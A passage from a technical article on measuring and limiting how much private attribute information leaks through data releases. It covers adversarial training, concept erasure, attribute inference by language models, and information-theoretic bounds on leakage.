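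1. The encoder computes vectors for a batch of tweets, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. Each classifier changes its weights to reduce its own loss.
3. The encoder changes its weights to make the task classifier's loss smaller and the adversary's loss larger.

If L stands for the loss, the adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), s), while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), s).

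The number λ sets how much hiding the gender counts relative to predicting the mood. Programmers usually implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. The gradient determines how the weights change, so the reversal pushes the encoder's weights in a direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse.

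If training works as intended, the vector ends up independent of gender and the adversary is right half the time. But the adversary can also be right half the time because the encoder has learned to evade that one classifier. In an extreme case, the encoder outputs +1 for women and −1 for men. The adversary learns that positive numbers mean "female", so the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to swap the signs. The adversary is then wrong about everyone, and once it adapts, the encoder swaps them back. Over the course of training, the adversary is right about half the time, yet the number almost always reveals gender. Anyone who freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on its output can learn which sign currently means "female" from a handful of examples. The built-in adversary's score therefore gives only a lower bound on the leak.

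### Tweets and a second classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this with real tweets. In their main experiment, the public task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and the secret was the author's race. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and words, and mostly reflect dialect. Each race label applied to half the tweets, so chance accuracy was 50%.

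After 50 passes through the training data, the built-in adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

They repeated the test with a different public task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, and with gender and age as secrets.

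| Public task | Secret | Fresh attacker, no protection | Built-in adversary's distance from 50% | Fresh attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

For race in the sentiment task, adversarial training eliminated more than half of the attacker's gain over chance. For gender, it eliminated only 1.6 of the 10.1 points, even though the built-in adversary's accuracy was within half a point of 50%.

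Overfitting alone does not explain the leakage, because the encoder failed to hide the attribute even in the tweets it was trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the attackers were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time. Rare words may be part of the reason, since training adjusts the encoder's representation of a rare word only a few times. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed.

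A stronger built-in adversary helped in some settings. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 while keeping the fresh attacker's at 300. The largest version reduced the fresh attacker's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, and one with 500 units reduced it for age from 57.3% to 54.3%. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary improved on the original. Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered the attacker's accuracy for age to 53.2%, but in the sentiment task it reduced the task classifier's accuracy to chance.

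They also trained several adversaries at once, each from different random starting weights, but no setting removed the leak completely. With five adversaries, the fresh attacker's accuracy fell to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With two, its accuracy for race rose to 57.4%, and with ten, the encoder could not learn the public task at all.

Leakage was higher when the task was correlated with the secret. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the sentiment data in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not succeed just by recognising the sentiment. The attacker was right 60.6% of the time after standard adversarial training, and between 63.8% and 69.4% of the time when the built-in adversary was larger.

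### When the recovered signal fails on new data

A classifier can also pick up patterns that hold only in one collection of texts. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) give the example of the word "bling" in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. It might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The team, which included Elazar, repeated the age and gender experiments and then applied the attackers to other texts.

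The attackers were right 53.5% of the time for age and 53.7% for gender after adversarial training, on tweets from the original collection by people who were not in the training data. Barrett and colleagues then tested the same attackers, without retraining them, on two other sets of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Accuracy also fell for the encoder trained without protection, from 67.9% for age in the original collection to between 50% and 51% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on chance features of one sample.

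Their objection weakens the age and gender results considerably. The original collection has only 436 authors, so a test set of 10,000 sentences probably represents a few dozen people, whose favourite topics could easily push accuracy a few points away from 50%. However, the attackers' failure on other texts doesn't show that the vectors were independent of age and gender. An attacker who knew some bloggers' ages could have trained on blogs, but Barrett and colleagues tested only attackers trained on tweets. They did not retest race, where Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leak.

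### Motion sensors, voices and faces

Chen and colleagues trained new attackers against six earlier methods that use adversarial training to alter data. Their attacker runs the protection method on data with known attributes and trains a new classifier on the altered versions. This requires access to the method, which is realistic if the method is part of an app that anyone can install. They also give the attacker the data the developer used to train the method.

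They report results as a normalised accuracy gain,

max(0, (A − C) / (A₀ − C)),

where A is a classifier's accuracy on the altered data, C is chance accuracy, and A₀ is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered data. A score of 0% means no gain over a constant guess, and 100% means that the alteration did not hinder the classifier at all.

Their first test used Motion Sense, which contains accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 24 people. The public task was to recognise the activity, and the private attributes were the person's gender and identity. Always guessing the more common gender is right 57.0% of the time, while a classifier trained on unaltered data is right 98.0% of the time. The table gives normalised gains for the "built-in" classifier, which the method was trained to defeat, and the "fresh" classifier, which was trained afterwards.

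| Method | Gender, built-in | Gender, fresh | Identity, built-in | Identity, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| MSDA | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

A newly trained attacker predicted gender correctly 83.3% of the time against GAP. GAP's built-in adversary had done exactly as well as a constant guess, which counts as perfect protection by the usual standard. The new attacker also picked the right person out of 24 in 48.1% of cases, compared with 5.3% for a constant guess. The gap between the built-in adversary and the new attacker is far larger than in the tweet experiments.

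Chen and colleagues then hid gender in AudioMNIST recordings while preserving the spoken digit, and in CelebA's celebrity photographs while preserving whether the person was smiling and looked young. The next table gives the accuracy of newly trained classifiers and includes PASS, the method Chen and colleagues propose.

| Method | Voices: gender | Voices: digit | Faces: gender | Faces: smiling |
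|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| ADV | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| GAP | 82.6% | 29.0% | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| MSDA | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| BDQ | 93.6% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 92.4% |
| PPDAR | 96.1% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| MaSS | 97.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| PASS | 79.9% | 96.7% | 61.3% | 92.2% |
| Constant guess | 80.0% | 10.0% | 59.4% | 50.8% |

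On faces, four of the six earlier methods barely hindered the attacker. GAP came closest to hiding gender in the voice recordings, but only by making most of the digits unrecognisable.

### Random substitution

PASS does without a built-in adversary. Instead of altering a recording, it replaces it with another one, chosen partly at random. Chen and colleagues first draw 4,096 samples from the training data to serve as substitutes. For each new recording x, a neural network computes a vector f(x), and each substitute x′ has a vector g(x′) that the system learns during training. The probability of choosing x′ is proportional to

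exp(cos(f(x), g(x′)) / 0.01),

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Similar substitutes are therefore much more likely than dissimilar ones.

Training has three aims. The substitute should have the same digit as the original. Each original should produce a fairly narrow range of substitutes, which preserves its other features. The recordings of each gender, taken together, should produce as wide a range of substitutes as possible. Any one substitute may then stand for only a few originals, but these include recordings of both women and men.

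The last aim puts a ceiling on the leak. The release Z is one of 4,096 recordings, so its entropy is at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Therefore

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) ≤ 12 − H(Z|S).

Training raises H(Z|S), the average entropy of the substitutes within each gender, which lowers this ceiling. The developer calculates the ceiling on a particular dataset, so it may not hold for new speakers.

On Motion Sense, the newly trained attacker had zero normalised gain against PASS for both gender and identity, while the activity was still recognisable 96.8% of the time. The result held when Chen and colleagues trained PASS on only half the training data and gave the attacker all of it. Because the substitutes are real recordings, an activity classifier trained on ordinary data reached 96.5% accuracy on them without retraining.

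PASS has to meet the same standard as the methods it replaces. On faces, it clearly left a small leak, since the attacker beat the constant guess by about two points, with little variation between runs. On voices, the score of zero means that the attacker was 79.9% accurate, while the constant guess was 80.0% accurate. Even if that attacker were optimal, up to 0.322 bits could still leak. The zero is more informative on Motion Sense, where the genders are more evenly balanced. If the attacker there were optimal, chance-level accuracy would rule out leaks above 0.126 bits.

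A score cut off at zero can also leave it unclear whether the attribute leaks. In one test on AudioMNIST, Chen and colleagues used PASS to hide gender while preserving speaker identity, accent, age and digit. The gender classifier was then right 79.4% of the time, which also scores zero. A classifier that ignored the recordings and answered "female" 1% of the time would reach the same accuracy without having learned anything. So would one that answered "female" for 5% of the recordings and was right about 44% of those, which would be a real leak because 44% is more than twice the share of women in the data.

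In the same test, another classifier identified the speaker, out of 60, 72.7% of the time. This doesn't prove that gender leaked, even though a speaker's identity determines their gender. If the release is independent of gender, the speaker is a man with probability 80%, whatever was released. A classifier that always names the likeliest man could then be right up to 80% of the time. It would be wrong about every woman, which is consistent with the way PASS mixes the genders. A developer could check whether this happened by counting how often the identity classifier is right when it names a woman. Under independence, that can't be more than 20% of the time. A higher rate would prove that gender leaked, whatever the gender classifier scored.

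Besides reporting accuracy, Chen and colleagues tabulated the gender of each original in Motion Sense against the gender of its substitute and found the two nearly independent. Knowing the substitute's gender therefore barely helps in guessing the original's. However, an attacker sees which recording PASS chose, not just its gender, and some male substitutes might mostly replace recordings of women.

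### Removing a concept from a representation

Researchers also try to remove an attribute from vectors that a model has already produced, which is called concept erasure. LEACE, a widely used method, changes the vectors as little as possible while making the average vector the same for people with and without the attribute. After this change, no classifier that uses a weighted sum of a vector's numbers can achieve a lower average loss than making the same prediction for everyone. But groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. For example, the women's vectors might all lie near zero while the men's lie far away in two opposite directions, so that both groups average zero.

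*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to face vectors from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA. It measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for an attacker who learns nothing.

| Attacker after LEACE | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
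| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result follows from the mathematics of LEACE, so it isn't evidence about leakage on new data. In the third, a small neural network could still recover the attributes well. None of the people in the test appeared in the data used to fit LEACE or train the attackers, so the signal it used carries over to new people, at least within one collection of photographs.

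He and colleagues also studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The public task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the secret was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, the vectors still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gave away. An attacker who had both the vectors and the diagnosis, and had to distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis, reached an area of 0.771. Comparing the vectors alone with the diagnosis alone would suggest no extra leakage, because the vectors gave an area of 0.804 and the diagnosis gave 0.886. Only 34 patients in each test set had a tube without a collapsed lung, so the evidence for that group is limited.

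One earlier defence made this leak worse, raising the neural-network attacker's area by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unprotected vectors. The defence subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, but much of that difference comes from the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the subtraction therefore overcorrects and creates a new difference.

Methods that target nonlinear attackers do better, but most still leak private information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared five earlier methods on three text datasets in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Two of the datasets draw on the same collection of tweets as Elazar and Goldberg's race experiments. They trained several nonlinear attackers and reported the most accurate one. Even against the best earlier method, that attacker beat the constant guess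 by 12 to 14 points when they had first adapted the language model to the public task, and by 8 to 12 points when they left the model unchanged.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. This measure combines the covariances between smooth functions of the vector and functions of the secret. For suitable families of functions, it is zero only when the vector and the secret are independent. Obliviator lowers an estimate of the measure in small steps. Akbari and colleagues continued until the attackers' accuracy fell to about the level of a constant guess, which happened on all three datasets, so chance accuracy was their stopping rule as well as their result. A different kind of attacker, trained only after they had stopped, would be a more demanding test.

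Other researchers also consider the problem unsolved. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it "largely an open problem", and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes erasure with nonlinear built-in adversaries as often incomplete and sometimes unstable.

### Language models as attackers

The attackers described so far must learn from examples with known attributes. A language model can infer attributes from text without such training, so anyone can get a new attacker by switching to another model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formalises an attack in which the attacker places a person's text between two pieces of instruction, asks an unmodified model for attributes such as age, location and gender, and revises the instructions to raise accuracy.

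*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a short post whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions shopping before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and recalls watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. From these clues, an attacker can place the writer in Doha and estimate an age of 28 to 33. The writer states neither city nor age, so a filter that deletes names, addresses and birth dates would not prevent either inference.

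Developers have responded with a text version of adversarial training. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) traces the dominant design to Staab and colleagues. In that design, one model infers attributes from a text, a second rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the two alternate. *GRASP* (2026) uses one model for both roles. It first adapts the model to rewrite texts, infer attributes and judge whether a rewrite preserves the meaning, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the rewriting.

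*AgentStealth* (2025) gives an example of the loop. The original text mentions travelling "with my husband", and the attacking model infers that the writer is married. The rewriting model changes this to "a partner", but the attacker still infers a relationship. When the rewriting model changes it again to "others", the attacker can no longer confirm the relationship with high confidence.

That result comes from the model the text was rewritten to defeat, just as the 49.0% in the tweet experiment came from the built-in adversary. A different model might notice clues this one missed. Lower confidence is also weaker evidence than lower accuracy, because the attacker's best guess may still be right. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more detailed check, in which the attacker examines the rewritten text and another model lists each attribute that still leaks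 and the exact words that reveal it. However, this attacker uses the same instructions as the one that guided the rewriting, so it isn't a new attacker either.

Measuring accuracy requires texts whose authors' true attributes are known. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers lack real-world datasets of this kind for studying these attacks and testing defences.

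## Can a test on data show that little has leaked?

An attacker who beats chance on new data proves that a release leaks, but one who fails may have been too weak. A classifier's cross-entropy, or log loss, gives a lower bound on the leak, and the gap between this bound and the actual leak quantifies the asymmetry.

Let q(s|z) be the probability that a classifier gives to the value s after seeing the release z. Its log loss is the average of −log₂ q(s|z), where s is each person's true value. For each person,

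−log₂ q(s|z) = −log₂ P(s|z) + log₂ (P(s|z) / q(s|z)).

The first term on the right averages to H(S|Z), and the second averages to the divergence between the true posterior and the classifier's. Subtracting both from H(S) gives

H(S) − log loss = I(S;Z) − Σ_z P(z) · D(P(S | Z = z) ‖ q(S | z)).

The left side is the lower bound, and the last term is the gap. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain why adversarial training fails. A method that pushes its built-in adversary's estimate of the leak to zero may only have widened the gap between that estimate and the actual leak. They call the remaining leak "potentially unbounded". For an attribute with k values, it cannot exceed log₂ k bits, a limit the developer knows without running any test.

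The health app reports the truth 75% of the time about a condition that half its users have. It leaks 0.189 bits, and four classifiers give four different lower bounds on this leakage.

| Probability given to the reported value | Accuracy | Log loss | Lower bound on the leak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 0.883 | 0.117 bits | 0.072 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0 bits | 0.189 |
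| 99% | 75% | 1.672 | −0.672 bits | 0.861 |

The last classifier is as accurate as the first, but it is so overconfident that its bound is useless. A developer who sees a bound near zero should also check the accuracy and correct the classifier's probabilities before concluding anything. They also have to measure the loss on new cases, since a classifier can memorise its training data and seem to find a leak where there is none.

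Tests of trained models have the same asymmetry. A model's generalisation gap is the difference between its average loss on new data and on its training data. *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large gap lets an attacker recognise training records. But a small gap does not show that little has leaked, because the paper also constructs a model whose gap shrinks to zero while an attacker identifies its training records perfectly.

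### Sampling error at chance

A finite test set adds a second uncertainty. If a classifier's true accuracy is A, its score on n independent cases will fall within about

1.96 · √(A(1 − A)/n)

of A in 95% of tests. On 1,000 balanced cases, a score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 53%. The last column of this table assumes, generously, that the classifier is the optimal attacker.

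| Test cases | Margin around a score of 50% | Share of people the release could still expose completely |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6% |
| 9,604 | 1.0 point | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.6% |

Developers often report that a classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This is weak evidence that little has leaked, because the smaller the test set, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference. With 100 balanced cases, a classifier needs at least 61 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would get that many only about 13% of the time.

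An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first names the largest acceptable accuracy, say 52%, and then has to show that the true accuracy is lower. To show this with 95% confidence on 1,000 cases, the measured accuracy would have to be 49.4% or less, which blind guessing would achieve only about a third of the time. With 4,000 cases, the threshold rises to 50.7%, and blind guessing passes about four times in five. A developer who wants to show that accuracy is near chance therefore has a reason to collect more data.

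These figures assume that the cases are independent, but recordings of the same person are not. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 6,000 AudioMNIST recordings, but the dataset has only 60 speakers. The margin of error around a score of 80% is one percentage point if every recording counts separately, but about ten if the classifier tends to be right about all of a speaker's recordings or none of them.

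More data also narrows the interval only around the accuracy of the classifier the developer tested. Even if a million cases show that this classifier guesses no better than chance, the optimal attacker might still be right every time.

### Estimating mutual information

Some developers estimate mutual information directly with a neural network. Most of these estimators give lower bounds, so a low estimate, like a failed attack, doesn't show that little has leaked. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) derives several of these bounds. The simplest, the Barber–Agakov bound, is the log-loss bound above. The paper describes it as impractical in general because it requires the probabilities of the quantity being predicted. But for gender or a diagnosis, the developer can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each value occurs.

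Two other estimators, InfoNCE and NWJ, do not need those probabilities. They train a network to score how well a secret and a release fit together, and compare true pairs with mismatched ones. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared at a time, while the variance of NWJ grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information. Neither problem is severe for a yes-or-no attribute, which has at most 1 bit of information. With 64 examples at a time, the limit on InfoNCE is 6 bits.

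*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the returned bound is no larger than 2 ln N + 5, in natural-log units. This is because N samples can easily miss an event with probability 1/N, and such events can account for most of the mutual information when it is large.

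For 1,000 samples the limit is about 27 bits, so no one could certify that a release reveals a whole 128-bit key. That would take more than 10¹⁸ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit as a sample size exponential in the mutual information. For one bit that is two samples, so the theorem is no excuse for failing to detect a leak of gender. It also doesn't help a developer show that the leak is small, because it concerns lower bounds.

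An upper bound requires knowledge of how the release depends on the secret. For any fixed distribution r over releases,

I(S;Z) ≤ Σ_s P(s) · D(P(Z | S = s) ‖ r),

with equality if r is the true distribution of Z. The ceiling that Chen and colleagues lower when they train PASS is this bound, with r giving each of the 4,096 substitutes the same probability. It needs P(Z | S = s), which a developer can only estimate from a sample of people.

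*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) considers the common case in which the developer knows exactly how the release depends on the data, P(Z|X). Replacing S with X in the formula gives an upper bound on I(X;Z), which is also an upper bound on I(S;Z) by the data processing inequality. But a release that identifies one of ten equally common digits must carry about 3.3 bits about the recording. The bound can't fall below that, so it is uninformative for an attribute that can leak at most one bit.

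McAllester and Stratos also propose writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimating each with an upper bound. The difference can be too high or too low, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information and cannot certify that a leak is small. It worked better than lower-bound estimators in their simulations, though, which makes it useful for measuring large leaks.

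### Can data give a ceiling?

In general, a test on data cannot show that little has leaked. Suppose each release is a 64-bit number, and someone has tossed a coin for every possible number to put it on a "female" or a "male" list. A person's release is a random number from the list for their gender. The number determines gender completely, so one bit leaks if women and men are equally common. But 10,000 test cases would almost certainly contain 10,000 different numbers, with no visible pattern in the genders. Only someone with the lists could tell these data from data in which nothing had leaked.

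*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the optimal attacker's error rate from examples of secrets and outputs, without knowing how the system works. The traditional method counts how often each secret produces each output. If an output never appeared in the examples, this method can only guess the most common secret, so a system can look private just because there were too few examples. Nearest-neighbour methods instead guess from the most similar outputs in the examples, which helps if similar outputs tend to come from the same secret.

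In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples to converge and the nearest-neighbour method needed 333. With a different noise setting, both needed more than 150,000. In a system designed to make the nearest-neighbour method perform badly, it converged more slowly than counting. All of these estimates approach the true error rate given unlimited examples, but Cherubin and colleagues emphasise that no estimator's accuracy can be guaranteed on a finite sample. They recommend running several and using the one that converges fastest. They could tell when an estimate had converged because they knew the true error rate of the systems they had built, which a developer testing a real release doesn't know.

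Estimates of Bayes security also converge to the true value as the data grows, but with no guarantee of how much data is enough. When Chatzikokolakis and colleagues look for the worst pair of secret values, they can skip some pairs because total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality. If accents a and b each have a Bayes security of at least 0.97 when paired with accent c, then the pair a and b has at least 0.94. Differential privacy has no such convergent estimator, because a mechanism could violate it in a case too rare for any test to detect.

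Rare secret values cause a similar problem for maximal leakage, which gives a value the same weight whether one person in a million has it or half the population does. If a release reveals the one-in-a-million value with certainty, a sample of 10,000 people will miss the leak 99% of the time. Issa and colleagues show that no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough unless the developer knows a minimum probability for the rarest value. If the secret is one of two genders, each with at least a 20% share, and there are 4,096 possible releases, their formula shows that about 26 million samples are enough to estimate maximal leakage to within 0.14 bits with 95% confidence, though a particular system may need far fewer.

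Under additional conditions, a test on data can put an upper limit on leakage. Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, work out when one attacker's failure limits how well any other can do. Their argument relies on the attacker's loss on its own training cases. An attacker who can choose any rule after seeing the sample does at least as well on it as the optimal attacker, whose loss on a large sample is close to its true loss. So if even the attacker who has seen the sample can't fit it, no attacker can do much better on new people.

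For a release with d possible values, Diaz and colleagues prove that the best log loss on n training cases exceeds the true minimum by at most

h(√((2d + ln(1/δ))/n)),

with probability 1 − δ, if n is at least 4(2d + ln(1/δ)). Here h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as in Fano's inequality. With 100,000 cases and 99% confidence, this allowance is 0.08 bits for a release with two values, 0.27 bits for one with 100, and 0.86 bits for one with 4,096. Data alone can thus certify a small leak for a decision such as "approved" or "rejected", but not for a recording. If almost every release is unique, the attacker can memorise the whole sample, and the training loss says nothing.

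For continuous releases, the guarantee assumes that the posterior varies smoothly with the release, and it weakens as the posterior varies more sharply. The attacker used in the test is a neural network with one hidden layer. In Diaz and colleagues' experiment, the release was a single number whose average differed slightly between two equally common groups. They trained more than 500 networks with 1,000 hidden units each on 100,000 cases. Even at the largest difference they tested, the guarantee was that every attacker's squared error would be at least 89% of the best network's. That bound would still allow an attacker to guess correctly about 67% of the time, although the optimal attacker is right only 54% of the time. The developer must also know how smooth the posterior is without knowing the posterior itself.

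A developer who designed the release mechanism can avoid much of this difficulty. The method in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* treats the mechanism as known and estimates only how common each value of the private data is. It then calculates the worst leak over the set of distributions close to that estimate, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an attacker failing. The guarantee fails only if the true distribution lies outside that set, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of samples.

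### Secrets that no feasible attacker can read

The 64-bit numbers can also be used to argue for chance accuracy as a privacy target. An attacker without the list can do no better than the developer, so it may seem unreasonable to say that the release leaks everything. Encryption also relies on the difference between information being present and someone being able to use it.

Suppose a clinic encrypts a yes-or-no diagnosis with a random one-bit key that it never reuses. Like the couple's combined test result, the ciphertext reveals the secret only to someone who also has the other piece, in this case the key. Most encryption, though, uses keys much shorter than the messages. An attacker with unlimited time could try every 128-bit key on a patient's file, and almost certainly only the right one would produce readable text, so the ciphertext alone carries nearly all the information in the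 file.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. Such encryption leaks its message in this sense, even if the message is a single bit. An attacker with unlimited computing power could encrypt "yes" and "no" with every random number the method allows and see which one produced the ciphertext. The mutual information is therefore as large as it can be, and the Bayes security is 0. A developer who insisted on I(S;Z) = 0 would have to reject public-key encryption, although no attacker with feasible computing power gains anything from the ciphertext if the encryption is sound.

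Cryptographers use a standard called semantic security, which accepts such a scheme. Issa and colleagues describe the definition by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. An attacker's advantage is how much seeing the ciphertext increases the probability of correctly guessing a given function of the message. This advantage must be negligible for every attacker that runs in time polynomial in the message's length, for every prior, and for every function of the message that can be computed in polynomial time.

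Semantic security therefore requires chance accuracy, but it closes the loopholes that make chance accuracy a weak target elsewhere. A release whose leak is masked by an 80/20 prior fails, because the attacker must also stay at chance when the two values are equally common. The bank's app that confirms some low incomes fails because "is this income low?" is one of the functions the attacker must not guess better than chance. An app that discloses the truth about one user in a hundred also fails, because it raises accuracy on a balanced attribute by half a percentage point, however long the messages are.

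If the attacker has unlimited computing time, the standard becomes one based on mutual information. Issa and colleagues cite work by Mihir Bellare and others that bounds such an attacker's advantage from above and below using the largest mutual information over all priors.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues turn the idea of a limited attacker into a measure of leakage. They choose a family V of classifiers, for instance all networks of a certain size, and define the usable information about S in Z as

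I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

H_V(S|Z) is the lowest log loss that any classifier in the family V can reach with the release, and H_V(S) is the lowest without it. The measure is never negative because V must include classifiers that ignore the release. If V contains every possible function, the measure equals mutual information. Otherwise, it is the highest lower bound on mutual information that can be obtained from the log loss of a classifier in V, provided that some classifier in V outputs the prior.

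Suppose, for example, that a release is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, at random, for every man, which is the kind of leak LEACE can leave behind. A classifier that uses a weighted sum can extract no usable information from this release. If the number is squared first, the same kind of classifier can extract a full bit, provided women and men are equally common. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses it to explain the measure.

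Calculating usable information takes little more work than running an ordinary attack. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) does it by training two models, one with the input and one without. For a private attribute with a few values, the model without the input only has to learn how common each value is.

Unlike mutual information, usable information has an upper limit that a developer can estimate from data without knowing the mechanism. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from n cases is off by at most

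4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how well the family can fit random labels, and B is the largest size that the logarithm of a predicted probability can have. If every classifier keeps its probabilities between 1% and 99%, the second term is about 0.11 bits for 100,000 cases at 95% confidence. The first term adds more, especially for large neural networks, so the guarantee can be loose even though it covers every classifier in the family.

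A measurement of usable information covers only the family of classifiers it is defined for. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide an attribute from one type of neural network. The protection worked against that type but failed when they attacked the representations with different ones. A developer who reports usable information should therefore name the family and choose one that includes the classifiers attackers are likely to build.

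A semantically secure cipher and an altered recording can both hold a classifier to 50%, but only the cipher comes with an argument that other efficient attackers would also fail. Cryptographers usually argue that any efficient attacker who beat chance could also solve a mathematical problem they assume is hard. This argument covers attackers nobody has built yet, but it fails if the assumption is false.

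Training examples were often all that a fresh attacker needed to defeat altered data, but they don't help against secure public-key encryption, even though anyone can make as many as they like by encrypting known messages. The encryption achieves this by making the ciphertext useless for the public task as well, except to someone with the private key, who can also read the secret attribute.

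## What must the public task give up to hide the secret?

An empty release leaks nothing, so protection means little unless the release is still useful for the public task. A developer therefore needs to measure both how accurately a classifier can predict Y from the release and how accurately an attacker can predict S from it.

A single score that combines utility and privacy can hide why a method did badly. Chen and colleagues rank methods by the average normalised accuracy gain for the attributes to keep, minus the average for the attributes to hide. On AudioMNIST, with gender as the attribute to hide, GAP scored −7.1 points and MaSS −7.2. But GAP's normalised gain was 21.2% for the digit and 13.3% for gender, while MaSS's was 99.5% and 88.9%. The scores were nearly equal even though GAP had ruined the recordings and MaSS had barely protected them. The score also fails to distinguish unaltered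 recordings from an empty release, since both get zero.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi and colleagues express the two aims as an optimisation problem, which they call the privacy funnel. The developer looks for the way of computing Z from X that gives the smallest I(S;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) at or above R bits. The problem is the reverse of the information bottleneck, an older method that compresses X as far as possible while keeping information about another variable.

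The original funnel rewards information about the whole of X. A developer with a particular task would instead maximise I(Y;Z) while limiting I(S;Z), which can lead to a very different release. Suppose X consists of two yes-or-no facts, S and Y. Each is evenly split, and they agree for 80% of people. A release that discloses only whether they agree contains 0.72 bits of information about X and none about S. It therefore meets the definition of perfect privacy in *Bottleneck Problems* (2020), which requires a release to be independent of the secret but still informative about the data. But it is useless for predicting Y, because Y is "yes" for half the people whose two facts agree and half of those whose facts differ.

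The funnel is hard to solve because a mixture of two acceptable releases may not be acceptable. Always reporting a bit truthfully or always reversing it preserves all its information, but choosing between the two with a hidden coin toss preserves none. Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges the two released values whose merger reduces the leak most, as long as R bits remain. It may not find the best release, and it never considers randomised ones. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

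### A limit on task information

Whatever method the developer uses,

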